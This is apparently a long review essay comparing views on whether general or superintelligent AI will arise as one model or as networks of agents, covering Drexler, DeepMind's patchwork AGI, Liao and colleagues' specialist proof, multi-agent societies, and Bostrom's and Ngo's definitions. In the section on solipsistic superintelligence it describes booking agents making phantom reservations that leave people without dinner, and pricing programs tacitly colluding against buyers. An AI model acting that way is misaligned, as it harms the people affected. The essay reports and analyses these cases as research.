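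A general agent handles an unfamiliar task by learning it, whereas in Drexler's model a separate group of services builds a new service for the task. One interprets the client's request, another proposes a design, others train the new system or try to break it, and after release another gathers feedback and produces upgrades. He pictures the existing services as tiles that cover part of a space of possible tasks. If a request falls in a gap between tiles, the builders take longer to handle it than an existing service would, but they add a new tile. If they can fill any gap, the whole collection is general even though no single service is. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services", his name for the model, plays the role that "general" plays in AGI.

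He thinks the usual definitions of superintelligence hide this possibility because they don't distinguish learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories would still seem intelligent. A person both learns and performs, but AI developers routinely separate the two. For example, a fleet of self-driving cars sends its experience to a central system, which trains an improved version that every car downloads. The fleet learns this way even though no single car does. On this view, GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories describes one component of a larger system, which may be able to learn even if that component can't store memories.

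Drexler treats Good's intelligence explosion in the same way. He accepts that AI can speed up AI research, but points out that research consists of many loosely connected jobs, including benchmark design, the search for better network structures and chip design. None of these requires competence at everything. If AI systems take over the jobs one by one, research as a whole speeds up, and no system needs to rewrite itself.

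Drexler's main evidence comes from human organisations, which already do things no individual could. Different people can learn organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations at the same time because these subjects depend little on one another. A chemical company needs all four, but its managers can coordinate the specialists without knowing most of what they know. Drexler sees little to gain from combining such jobs in one mind, even for a machine without human limits on memory and attention.

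Building a single model with broad abilities turned out to be much easier than Drexler forecast. In 2019, separate networks recognised faces, classified images, played Go and translated French, and he expected diminishing returns from extending any one system across the range of human knowledge. GPT-5 reads, does mathematics, interprets images and transcribes speech, though specialised models might still do each job better or more cheaply.

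Another difficulty is that Drexler settles part of the argument by definition. He says "comprehensive" means the same as "general", so anyone who thinks an AGI agent could offer more than the services do has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as unworkable. But two systems that can do the same tasks may differ in the cost and effort involved. Someone with an open-ended goal, such as making money, may prefer to give it to one agent rather than a catalogue of services, even if the services could in principle be combined to do the same. Drexler thinks people will probably build AGI agents unless someone actively prevents it, but he expects them to arrive late, built in a world that already has superintelligent services.

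### General ability in a network that nobody designed

In Drexler's model, developers assemble the services on purpose. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considers what happens if no one does. It defines AGI as a general-purpose system that can do any task humans routinely do. Its patchwork AGI hypothesis is that this ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. Most safety methods assume a single system whose developer can test it before release. A patchwork would have no such developer, and people might not immediately notice that it had arrived.

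The process starts with specialisation. Agents running on the same model still differ because each has its own tools and harness. A harness written for one field contains that field's knowledge and makes the model reason in the way the field requires. This improves the agent's work in that field and may make it worse at other things.

Specialist agents can combine their skills by routing tasks to one another. An agent that receives a task it can't do passes it to one with the right skill or tool, or splits it into parts. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, one agent finds news and company filings for a financial analysis, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to find trends, and an orchestrator writes the summary. They conclude that the group can do financial analysis even though no single member can.

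Agents from different companies can cooperate in this way only if they can find and understand one another, so the hypothesis also depends on common protocols. Two that already exist are the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting AI systems to data sources, and Agent2Agent, which is for messages between agents. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may contribute as much to general ability as improvements in the agents themselves.

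The best models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This creates demand for many inexpensive specialists and for routers that pick the right one. How quickly the network of agents grows depends on the cost of connecting them and reorganising work around them. When firms adopted electricity and computers, they first spent heavily on reorganisation, and measured productivity dipped before it rose. The network will remain sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but if standards bring the cost close to zero, it could become dense faster than anyone can build safeguards.

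AGI would then be a mature economy of agents in which people mainly orchestrate and verify, "a state of affairs" rather than an entity. Tomašev and colleagues compare such a network to a financial market, where prices combine the knowledge of many traders and the market can do things that no single trader can. On this account, asking which model is AGI could be as misplaced as asking which trader has the market's ability.

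The financial example shows that tools and access matter, which is part of the critics' case, but it does not show that a group can solve a problem too hard for every member. None of the agents can do the whole analysis because the designer gave each of them only some of the tools. One agent with search, a document reader and a way to run code might do all of it. Tomašev and colleagues also list an advantage of agents that are copies of one model, which is that they may coordinate well. But copies share the model's weaknesses, so any complementary skills would have to come from their tools, instructions and information. Whether teams of agents outperform single agents in experiments is a separate question.

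The argument from cost also has a gap, because a business that wants to avoid the most expensive model could use a small general model instead of a specialist. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists may stay slightly cheaper even if the best models get cheaper. But that saving might not cover the cost of finding the right specialist and checking its work.

Their treatment of people is hard to reconcile with the "state of affairs". They recognise that a network with enough human help could do almost anything, which would make the idea trivial. So they allow people to do narrow or physical jobs for the network only if the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work themselves, and even then they count it as patchwork AGI only in a weaker sense. An economy in which people orchestrate the agents would not meet that condition.

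Finally, the hypothesis requires the network to become general before any single agent does. Tomašev and colleagues supported this by noting that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours, but METR has since estimated the limit for Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours. Each such improvement shortens the period in which a network could be general while its members are not. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this and conclude only that AGI "may first emerge" as a patchwork, and that research on groups of agents will be useful even if it doesn't.

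### An attempt to prove that specialists win

Drexler and Tomašev's group argue from organisations, software and markets. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) try to derive the advantage of specialists mathematically in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue against relying on a single model because it has to compromise between tasks and needs far more data.

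They call the compromise the Average Trap. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to minimise its average loss, a measure of error, across all tasks. Imagine a model with one parameter, θ, and two equally common tasks. The loss is θ² on task A and (θ − 1)² on task B, so the ideal setting is 0 for A and 1 for B. The best compromise is 0.5, with an average loss of 0.25. Two separate models, one for each task, would have no loss. When one task's loss rises more steeply, the compromise moves towards that task's ideal setting, and the model does worse on the other task. If B's loss were 4(θ − 1)², for example, the best compromise would be 0.8, with a loss of 0.64 on A and 0.16 on B.

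Liao and colleagues generalise this to any number of tasks. The extra loss of the single model is approximately

Σ (α_k / 2) × (θ − θ_k)ᵀ H_k (θ − θ_k)

where α_k is the share of task k in the total, θ_k is the ideal setting of the parameters for that task, and H_k measures how sharply its loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from the ideal. The sum is zero only if all the tasks have the same ideal setting. It stays small for a few related tasks, and Liao and colleagues expect it to grow as the range of tasks approaches that of AGI.

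The argument about data depends on the number of dimensions, meaning how many numbers it takes to describe an input. A photograph of a clock has thousands of pixels, but if nothing in the picture changes except the time, one number is enough to tell the photographs apart. Liao and colleagues assume that real tasks are similar, with the inputs for each task lying on a surface of d dimensions within the full input space of D dimensions, where d is much smaller than D.

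A learner that can rely only on similar inputs having similar answers needs examples close to every input it may receive. With N examples spread through D dimensions, the typical gap between neighbours shrinks as N^(−1/D), and so does the error. Halving the gap takes 2^D times as many examples, which is 16 times as many in 4 dimensions and about a million times as many in 20. For K specialists that share the examples equally and each work only on their own d-dimensional surface, Liao and colleagues calculate a total error of roughly K × (N/K)^(−1/d).

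With 20 dimensions in the input, 4 in each task and 10 specialists, the two formulas give these values:

| Training examples | One learner | Ten specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 100 million | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 0.06 |

At a million examples the single learner's error bound is lower, because each specialist has seen only a tenth of the data and the formula adds up ten errors. The curves cross at about 1.8 million examples, and beyond that the specialists' bound is lower by a growing margin. Liao and colleagues call the specialists' advantage exponential, although their abstract on the conference's website claims only "superior generalization and efficiency". Both formulas leave out constant factors, so the table compares the shapes of two curves and does not predict the error of any real system.

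The crossing point is also sensitive to the choice of formula. The theorem that Liao and colleagues cite for the single learner has the exponent −1/(D + 2), which allows for noise in the data, but they use −1/D in the comparison. If both sides keep the extra 2, the specialists still win eventually, but the crossing point in this case moves from 1.8 million examples to about 4 billion, more than two thousand times as many.

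### What the proof takes for granted

A more serious problem with the comparison is that Liao and colleagues let each specialist work on its own four-dimensional surface but make the single learner cover all twenty dimensions, as if it could not benefit from the data lying on such surfaces. Even a very simple single learner can benefit, such as a program that answers each question by copying the answer to the most similar question in its records. If every question lies on one of ten surfaces, so do the program's records, and the distance to the nearest record depends on how crowded that surface is, not on the empty space around it. Ignoring noise, the program's error on each task shrinks as (N/K)^(−1/d), exactly as a specialist's does, even though the program isn't told which surface each question lies on.

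Elsewhere in the paper, Liao and colleagues accept something similar for the kind of network behind today's language models. Their formula for how such a network's error falls as it gains parameters uses d, the dimension of the task, rather than D. They switch to D when they later compare the single model with the specialists, and without that switch there is no exponential advantage.

They also first assume that every input reaches the right specialist, then calculate the loss from routing mistakes. With ten specialists, sending an input to the wrong one produces about two thirds of the largest possible loss. If the largest possible loss is 1, the specialists' lead of 0.22 at 100 million examples disappears when the router misdirects a third of the inputs. A neural-network router needs about ten times as many examples to be as reliable with a hundred specialists as with ten. Liao and colleagues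 suggest that agents can collect almost unlimited examples by acting in the world and seeing what works, but a single model run as an agent can do that too.

They conclude from these costs that there is a best number of specialists, because too few gives too little specialisation and too many makes routing unreliable. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from their formula. They label the term K × C / N^(1/d), where C is a constant, as falling with the number of specialists, K, but it rises. It could fall only if dividing the work more finely made each task simpler, so that d shrank as K grew, and they don't include such a relationship.

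The Average Trap depends on the shape of the losses. Liao and colleagues assume that each task's loss is strictly convex near its ideal setting, so moving any parameter away from that setting makes the loss worse. Suppose the model in the toy example has two parameters, a and b, and the loss is a² on task A and (b − 1)² on task B. The setting a = 0, b = 1 is then perfect for both tasks, so no compromise is needed. This example violates the assumption because changing b doesn't affect task A's loss. Strict convexity rules out models that handle different tasks with different parameters, which large models may have ample capacity to do.

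Liao and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are not convex and have flat regions of this kind, but they argue that the trap remains as long as the tasks pull the parameters in conflicting directions. They are right, but how much conflict remains in a very large network has to be measured. Their argument about data also assumes a model big enough to fit every training example of every task. In such a model, learning one task has not worsened the fit to another task's training examples.

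Tasks may share much of their structure, too. Almost all office work uses language, for example, and much of it uses arithmetic. Liao and colleagues' main results assume that the tasks have nothing in common, which they call a best case for specialists, and an appendix adds an overlap, γ, that runs from 0 to 1. The penalty from the Average Trap shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ. To reach a target error ε, the specialists need roughly K^d × ε^((1 − γ)(D − d)) times as much data as the single model. In the running example, with a target error of 0.1, they need a trillionth as much data when nothing overlaps, one ten-thousandth as much when half does, and the same amount when three quarters does. Liao and colleagues say that the specialists keep an advantage unless the overlap is complete, but that holds only as the target error approaches zero.

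Critics and the people who rank AI by general ability disagree about how much the tasks overlap, which is an empirical question. Drexler remarks that chemistry and customer relations depend little on each other, which amounts to a guess that the overlap is low. But a wide variety of AI abilities improve together as training grows, which suggests that the overlap may be high. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in many areas at once despite any penalty for generality, although perfect specialists might have done better still.

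Liao and colleagues extend the argument from a router to whole teams, in which agents pass results along a network of connections. Errors can build up along the way: if ten agents work in a chain and each succeeds 95% of the time, the chain succeeds only about 60% of the time. To reduce errors before they spread, Liao and colleagues recommend placing agents that check or vote after long chains and before critical decisions. They also prove that a team's error will eventually fall faster than a single model's if the total sensitivity of the result to its members' errors is finite. That total can be finite but enormous, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a given team will beat a given model on a realistic budget.

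In their section on alternative views, they respond to the objection that multi-agent systems often fail in practice. They attribute the failures to badly designed connections, and say that most current frameworks are fixed pipelines "masquerading as true Agentic AI". Some failures surely have that cause. But if they count every success as support for the theory and blame every failure on bad design, no result can count against it. They would need a way to recognise a good design before seeing how it performs.

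They also consider the view that making single models larger will be enough. They answer that returns are diminishing and that very few researchers "firmly admit" that AGI has come. The second point describes opinion, which has since changed, as Brockman's and Huang's statements about Astra show.

### Specialists inside a single model

The strongest objection to the proof is that a large model may contain its own specialists. A mixture-of-experts model is a single network with a built-in router, which activates only a few of the network's many small sub-networks, called experts, for each piece of text. Developers train the router and the experts together, so the router learns from the results which experts to use.

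Drexler describes a 2017 translation system by Noam Shazeer and colleagues. A managing component selected several "expert" components from a pool of thousands, all identical in design. During training, the experts came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning without being assigned them. The arrangement let the system grow up to a thousand times larger with little extra computation. Drexler took this as evidence that division of labour is a natural feature of intelligent systems. It is also evidence that labour can be divided within a single model.

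Liao and colleagues agree that mixture-of-experts models rest on the same principle as their specialist agents, and they cite the success of such models in support of their theory. They list three differences between agents and experts. Agents have separate parameters and can reason over many steps, while experts work within a single pass through the network. Agents can connect in any pattern, while an expert is one step from its router. Agents can also use tools, look things up and revise their work.

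These differences are real, but the calculation with N, K and d uses none of them. It compares a learner that ignores the structure of its data with a set of specialists behind a router, and Liao and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models as the second kind. If the calculation is sound, it supports one large model with internal experts as much as a team of agents. It could explain why specialisation helps, but not why the specialists should be in separate systems.

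The reasons for doing that lie outside the theorem. An expert inside a network can't open the company's ledger, because access comes from the software around the model. A business can pay for one cheap agent to do one job, but it can't buy a single expert out of someone else's network. A separate agent can also check a result it didn't help produce, and a person can sign it. Drexler accepts that a single opaque system could contain the same division of labour, but objects that nobody outside could see how it was organised. He prefers separate services largely because engineers can test them one at a time, set them to criticise one another and reuse those that have proved reliable.

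## The case that intelligence is social

Drexler and Tomašev's group describe a network of services or agents as one route to general ability. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, make the stronger claim that a single mind was never the right unit of intelligence, even for people. They call the familiar picture of one mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

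Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with a person. Critics doubt that "human scale" has a clear meaning, because much of what a person can do comes from other people. An accountant who values a half-finished contract relies on written numbers, double-entry bookkeeping and accounting rules that took centuries to develop. Someone with the same brain but without these tools could not value the contract.

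Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and his colleague James Manyika had already argued this in *AI Is Evolving*. They use the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a test for AI systems written by nearly 1,000 experts in more than 100 fields. One question asks for a translation of a Roman tombstone inscription, and another asks about a hummingbird's tendons. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika suspect that the median person would score close to zero, while the best models of the time scored between 3.3% and 18.8%. In their view, researchers have quietly moved from comparing AI with individual people to comparing it with people collectively. That is true of this exam, but not of Hendrycks and colleagues' psychometric score, which only measures AI up to the level of one well-educated adult.

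### Language, writing and institutions

To support their forecast, Evans and his co-authors argue that each earlier "intelligence explosion" created a new social unit of thought rather than upgrading the individual brain. Primate intelligence, they say, grew with the size of the group, not the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let knowledge accumulate over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy let people coordinate over longer periods than any of them could plan for. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the whole economy, but the accounting system did work that he could not have done alone.

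According to Evans and colleagues, large language models continue this series because developers train them on the written record of that social activity. The next step would be mixed societies in which one person directs many agents, one AI serves many people, or an agent facing a hard problem copies itself, gives each copy part of the problem and combines the results. They expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of agents and eventually trillions, and they compare the growth of such a society to the growth of a city.

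*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, applies the idea to AGI. It says AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. This resembles the patchwork AGI hypothesis, except that here people are full members of the society. In *Agent networks* (2026), Mark Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, says the essay places the collective intelligence in the rules, procedures and precedents of the scaffold, so performance does not depend directly on whether a person, an AI or a group fills a given role. Evans and colleagues use the example of a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever holds them. Neely accepts this for the quality of the output, but argues that a named person must be accountable for the whole system.

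Writing is the historical example that best supports the argument. The scribe's brain was much like those of his ancestors who could not write, so the gain must have come from the new arrangement. The primate example is weaker because the individual improved along with the group. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika report that primates with larger troops tend to have larger brains, and describe a feedback loop in which people could form larger societies only by growing brains able to model one another.

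The inventors of writing could not build a better brain, so all their progress had to come from organisation. AI developers can improve the individual model as well. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gets about 1.5 times better for its price, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and improved algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Together, these increase effective computing power roughly tenfold a year. If that lasted ten years, the increase would be ten-billion-fold. Developers could use it to run more copies of today's systems or to build much larger models. We cannot predict from history how they will divide it between the two, because no earlier society had that choice.

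Evans and colleagues therefore have a good case that organisation can produce large gains even when individuals stay the same, but their case for ruling out a single powerful system is much weaker. In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) makes the more modest claim that better coordination between agents is one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new kinds of technology and AI that improves itself.

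### An experiment on dialogue inside one model

As evidence from AI, Evans and colleagues cite an experiment that two of them helped run. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working before they answer. The training method, reinforcement learning, rewards correct answers without specifying how to reach them. Kim and colleagues thought the models might have learned to reason by imitating a conversation.

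The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, including one built from the same base as each. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four signs of dialogue in the written working: a question followed by an answer, a change of perspective, a conflict between perspectives, and a reconciliation. For problems of the same difficulty and working of the same length, DeepSeek-R1's working was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain a question followed by an answer, and the difference for QwQ-32B was 46 points. Dialogue was also more common on harder problems.

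Gemini also divided each piece of working into separate "voices" and described the personality and expertise of each. In one chemistry problem, it found five voices in DeepSeek-R1's working, including a sceptic who rechecked assumptions, but only one in the ordinary model's. Kim and colleagues tested this method on transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed. It matched words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four.

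Gemini's skill at separating speakers in a debate can be checked because the real speakers are known. There is no such record for a single model's working, so that skill does not establish that the working contains several parties. The definitions are also broad, since "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives, although someone doing a sum alone might write the same thing. The counts are good evidence that reasoning models question and correct themselves more than ordinary models do. Whether that makes them societies is a matter of description, and Kim and colleagues do not decide whether the working is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

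### What happened when the researchers amplified the dialogue

Kim and colleagues tested whether dialogue improves accuracy by altering it inside a much smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of "features", each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They picked one that responds to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and is active mostly in conversation. Then they strengthened or weakened it while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player must combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, the player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

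| Surprise feature | Share of 1,024 puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Because the researchers changed the feature themselves, this is evidence of causation, not only correlation. Strengthening the feature increased all four signs of dialogue. It also made the model check its results against the target almost six more times per puzzle, and such checking is a large part of playing Countdown well. Kim and colleagues estimate that most of the gain in accuracy came directly from the feature and a smaller part came through checking and similar behaviors, though that split depends on the statistical model they chose.

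Other results in the same experiment suggest a smaller role for dialogue. When Kim and colleagues strengthened randomly chosen conversational features, accuracy rose only about 4 points more than when they strengthened random features unrelated to conversation, so most of the 28-point gain seems specific to the surprise feature. Weakening that feature reduced all four signs of dialogue but lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. The model's normal performance therefore seems to have depended little on the dialogue it already had, even though extra dialogue helped it a great deal.

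Evans and colleagues go further, writing that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks. The direct test of causation used a small model and one arithmetic game. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the evidence is a statistical link between dialogue and correct answers on the 8,262 problems.

Kim and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train small pretrained models on Countdown, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting but not dialogue. The accuracy of one model, Qwen-2.5-3B, rose from almost zero to about 58% in 250 steps. Over those steps, its output began to include questions to itself, disagreements with itself and, by step 120, the word "we".

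In a further test, they first showed some models solutions written as conversations and showed others solutions to the same problems written in a single voice. After 40 steps of training, the Qwen models that had seen conversations solved about 38% of puzzles, compared with 28% for those that had seen monologues. For a Llama model of similar size, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. Both groups had seen correct answers to the same problems, so the form of the solutions must have made the difference. But the Qwen model without this preparation eventually caught up with the one that had seen conversations, which suggests that the conversations mainly helped Qwen learn faster.

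All this happened within a single network. If an inner debate makes a model reason better, the improvement shows up in that model's test scores, so rankings of single models already count it. Developers obtained it by training one model harder, as a believer in cognitive depth would recommend. Evans and colleagues still regard it as support for their view, because they hold that good reasoning is a social process even inside one mind. But if a mind that argues with itself counts as a society, then so would a single superintelligent machine, and the claim that intelligence is social would no longer conflict with the picture they set out to refute.

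### Whether copies can form a society

Human groups benefit from differences between their members. Suppose eleven people vote on yes-or-no questions and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If the voters are instead copies of a model that is also right 70% of the time, and they always give the same answer, the majority is right 70% of the time, however many copies vote. If the copies agree completely on half the questions and err independently on the other half, the majority of eleven is right about 81% of the time.

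Real copies fall somewhere in between, because a model's output is partly random and each copy can have its own instructions and information. Randomness can lead copies to make different mistakes, but it won't correct a false belief they all acquired in training. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, cite studies which found that models trained on human feedback produce homogeneous outputs and pull people's language towards the same patterns. If people who work with AI also come to think more alike, a mixed society could lose some of the variety its human members would have brought.

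Agüera y Arcas and Manyika acknowledge that today's developers distil existing human output into one giant model and then freeze it. They say AI systems will need to "learn and diversify interactively and continually", as people do. So by their own account, the analogy with human societies depends on a kind of AI that was not yet standard when they wrote.

The inner voices in Kim's experiment offer a partial answer, because they suggest that one network can produce both a voice that guesses boldly and one that checks cautiously. This may help the network use knowledge it would otherwise leave unused, but it can't supply anything the network never learned.

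James Henry gives another answer in a blog post, *Cooperation Is Emergent* (2026). He argues that dividing work among a group requires scarcity, not different skills. A copy of a model that is watching the power grid cannot forecast the weather at the same moment, and a copy closer to a problem has information the others lack. He describes how one instance of Claude criticised a paper of his, a second helped him work out what was wrong, and a third helped rebuild it, though he calls this "one anecdote, not a benchmark". His argument explains why copies would share out a large job and how they could learn different things in different places. It gives no reason to expect that a group whose members all have the same information would solve a problem that none of them could solve alone.

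The human leaps also overcame a limit that affects models much less. A person has only one lifetime to learn in and can pass on knowledge only slowly, so no scribe could know everything that his city knew. A model can absorb a large part of the written record in a single training run, and developers can copy the trained model in full. Before it interacts with another agent, a model therefore already has much of what language and writing gave people. It would still benefit from institutions that settle disputes, assign responsibility and catch errors.

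### A powerful system trained as if it were alone

Trivedi and colleagues don't deny that developers could build a single mind with extraordinary abilities, but they argue that it would be unlikely to cooperate if its training had treated the rest of the world as a fixed background. They call this kind of training "solipsistic", after the philosophical idea that only one's own mind exists.

In their opening example, set in 2027, three AI booking services in San Francisco learn to make phantom reservations so that their own users always get a table. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and other programs raise prices because demand looks high. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although every system has done its job.

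A standard description of learning includes P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the system takes action a in state s. In training, these probabilities are usually fixed. After release, people and other programs adapt to the system's behavior, so the probabilities come to depend on its strategy, π, and are written P_π. Trivedi and colleagues call the resulting difference between its performance before and after release the train-test-deploy gap.

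The prisoner's dilemma is a simple example of the gap. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. Suppose a system learns from a record of ten rounds in which the other player always cooperated. It then meets a real player who cooperates first and afterwards copies the system's previous move.

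| Strategy | Score against the record | Score against the real player |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 50 | 14 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 |

Defection earns less than half as much as cooperation against a player who can respond, even though the record makes it look best by a wide margin. Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of optimisation "self-undermining", because the more a system exploits a pattern in people's behaviour, the more reason they have to change that behaviour.

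Trivedi and colleagues dispute the answer a developer might give, that a sufficiently intelligent system would predict the reaction. They argue that a powerful new system creates situations with no precedent to learn from, that people respond to predictions about themselves, and that there are too many combinations of possible responses to calculate. They add that even perfect prediction would not make the system's decisions legitimate, since people in open societies expect to be able to contest decisions that affect them.

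Their conclusion depends partly on their definition. In its extreme form, a solipsistic superintelligence can predict everything except the response to its own deployment, which almost directly implies that it will have trouble with other people. It is uncertain whether real training would leave such a gap. Developers can let systems practise with other agents, and the system in the example above would have learned to cooperate if it had practised against the player who copies its moves.

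Practice with others does not guarantee a good result either. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs that learned by competing with one another set prices above the competitive level without communicating. The sellers' programs cooperated at the buyers' expense. Trivedi and colleagues therefore use "cooperation" in a broader sense than friendly behaviour, to mean the process by which a whole society settles on beneficial arrangements and avoids harmful ones.

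Henry is more optimistic and expects agents that deal with one another for years and keep records to cooperate. He points to a tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980, in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The winning program cooperated first and then copied its opponent's previous move, although the rules didn't require cooperation. Trivedi and colleagues accept that repeated dealings between identifiable partners can produce cooperation, but they point out that many AI systems act anonymously or through intermediaries, and that their owners can retrain them or hide who is responsible. Who is right may depend on whether people build ways for agents to recognise one another and remember past conduct.

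### Cooperation in the Legg and Hutter score

Trivedi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as an example of the solipsistic approach. Those who use the score based on it, as Genewein and colleagues do, can reply that it already covers cooperation, because its computable environments can contain other players. The score gives simpler environments more weight, and a player that copies its opponent's last move takes only a few lines of code, so the repeated prisoner's dilemma counts for a fair amount. An agent that can't learn to cooperate in that game will lose points. The two positions aren't necessarily opposed, since the DeepMind researcher Joel Leibo co-authored both papers.

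The reply is correct, but the weights limit how well it answers the criticism. A program that simulates a town full of people would be enormously long, so its weight would be tiny. An agent could cooperate perfectly with simple programs, fail completely with human beings and still lose almost none of its score. Genewein and colleagues suggest giving more weight to tasks that interest people, which would help.

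The formula also uses the same set of environments for every agent. Players inside an environment can react to what an agent does, but they can't know in advance which agent they are about to meet. People, however, often read about a new system, form an opinion of the company behind it and change their behaviour before the system acts. AIXI, the theoretical agent at the top of the scale, can never meet another AIXI in these environments, because they are all computable and AIXI is not.

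## The reply that superintelligence was always allowed to be a group

Evans and colleagues attack the idea of a single mind that improves itself to godlike intelligence. Many people who use the three-level sequence don't hold that idea. They still place superintelligence after AGI, but they allow it to be a group, and some specify how many members it needs and how fast each must work. If they are right, the critics are objecting to a view already abandoned in the best-known book on superintelligence, published in 2014.

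### Bostrom's speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In that book, *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's online encyclopedia, defines one of them as a system that matches an ordinary human mind in ability but works far more quickly. At a thousand times human speed, it would finish a 2,000-hour working year in two hours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, which might cope by being tiny or living in a virtual world.

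A collective superintelligence is "composed of a large number of smaller intellects" (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*), and its overall performance across many very general domains must vastly exceed that of any existing cognitive system. It is best at work that its members can divide and do in parallel.

According to the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, a quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a typical person and is qualitatively much more intelligent. It could do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, though it need not be better or faster at those they can.

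Suppose the company in the earlier example has ten thousand subsidiaries, and one of them has the half-finished contract that is hard to value. A speed superintelligence could finish every subsidiary's report in an afternoon but might value the contract no better than an ordinary accountant. A collective superintelligence could give each subsidiary to a different member and combine the results. A quality superintelligence might value the contract using a method no accountant would have thought of.

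Quality in Bostrom's sense is close to what critics call cognitive depth. *Superintelligence 5* describes how a collective superintelligence can be improved by adding more intellects or organising them better, and better organisation is what critics mean by a better system architecture. Bostrom had therefore separated cognitive depth from system architecture before the critics wrote. The label ASI covers all his forms of superintelligence, so it does not distinguish one extraordinary mind from a very large number of ordinary ones.

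To count as a superintelligence, a group of AI agents would have to outperform even the best large corporations and scientific communities, because these are existing cognitive systems on a natural reading of the phrase.

### Ngo's scale of people and time

Bostrom's definition doesn't specify how many people a superintelligence must outperform. Richard Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, proposed a scale that does. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A 1-second AGI has to beat them at trivia and at recognising objects in pictures. A 1-hour AGI has to beat them at sitting exams, diagnosing patients and giving legal opinions, and a 1-month AGI at founding a start-up or making scientific discoveries. Ngo thinks a 1-year AGI would beat people at basically everything.

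The limit t applies only to the people, and Ngo told a commenter that the AI may take any amount of time. He chose time as his measure because he thinks staying coherent over a long task is very hard, even for humans, and because training networks on long tasks takes more computing power and produces less data.

To describe systems beyond the human level, he adds a second number. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t. Three systems show how the scale works:

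- **The language models of early 2023.** Ngo judged them to be 1-second AGIs and close to 1-minute AGIs.
- **Claude Opus 4.6.** METR's twelve-hour estimate covers only software tasks, whereas a 12-hour AGI would have to beat most experts at most kinds of cognitive work. The estimate therefore doesn't establish where the model belongs on the scale.
- **Superintelligence.** Ngo usually has in mind a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, a system that could outdo all of humanity working together for a year.

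The number of people matters more as the time t grows. Nobody can confer with a colleague in one second, so a billion people with one second each are little better than the best person among them. With a year each, they can divide the work, check one another and learn from early mistakes.

This scale compares AI with human groups, but n is the number of people, not the number of copies of the AI. Ngo sets aside how many copies run and for how long. He suggests measuring this by the fraction of the world's computing power a task needs, and he expects that an AI able to do a task at all will almost always need a negligible fraction. Critics who think architecture matters as much as depth would dispute that, because it implies that there are few tasks a million copies could do but one copy could not.

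He also gives little weight to projects that take people longer than a year, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, because people can almost always split them into parts that don't require understanding the whole. But finding the right split may be the hardest part of the project, since someone has to work out which intermediate results would lead to the theorem before a team can divide the work.

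### Definitions from AI companies and forecasters

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had set five levels to track its progress towards AGI. The company had shown them to employees at an all-hands meeting, according to Fortune (2024). Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels as chatbots, reasoners with human-level problem-solving, agents that can take actions, innovators that can aid in invention, and organisations, meaning AI that "can do the work of an organization".

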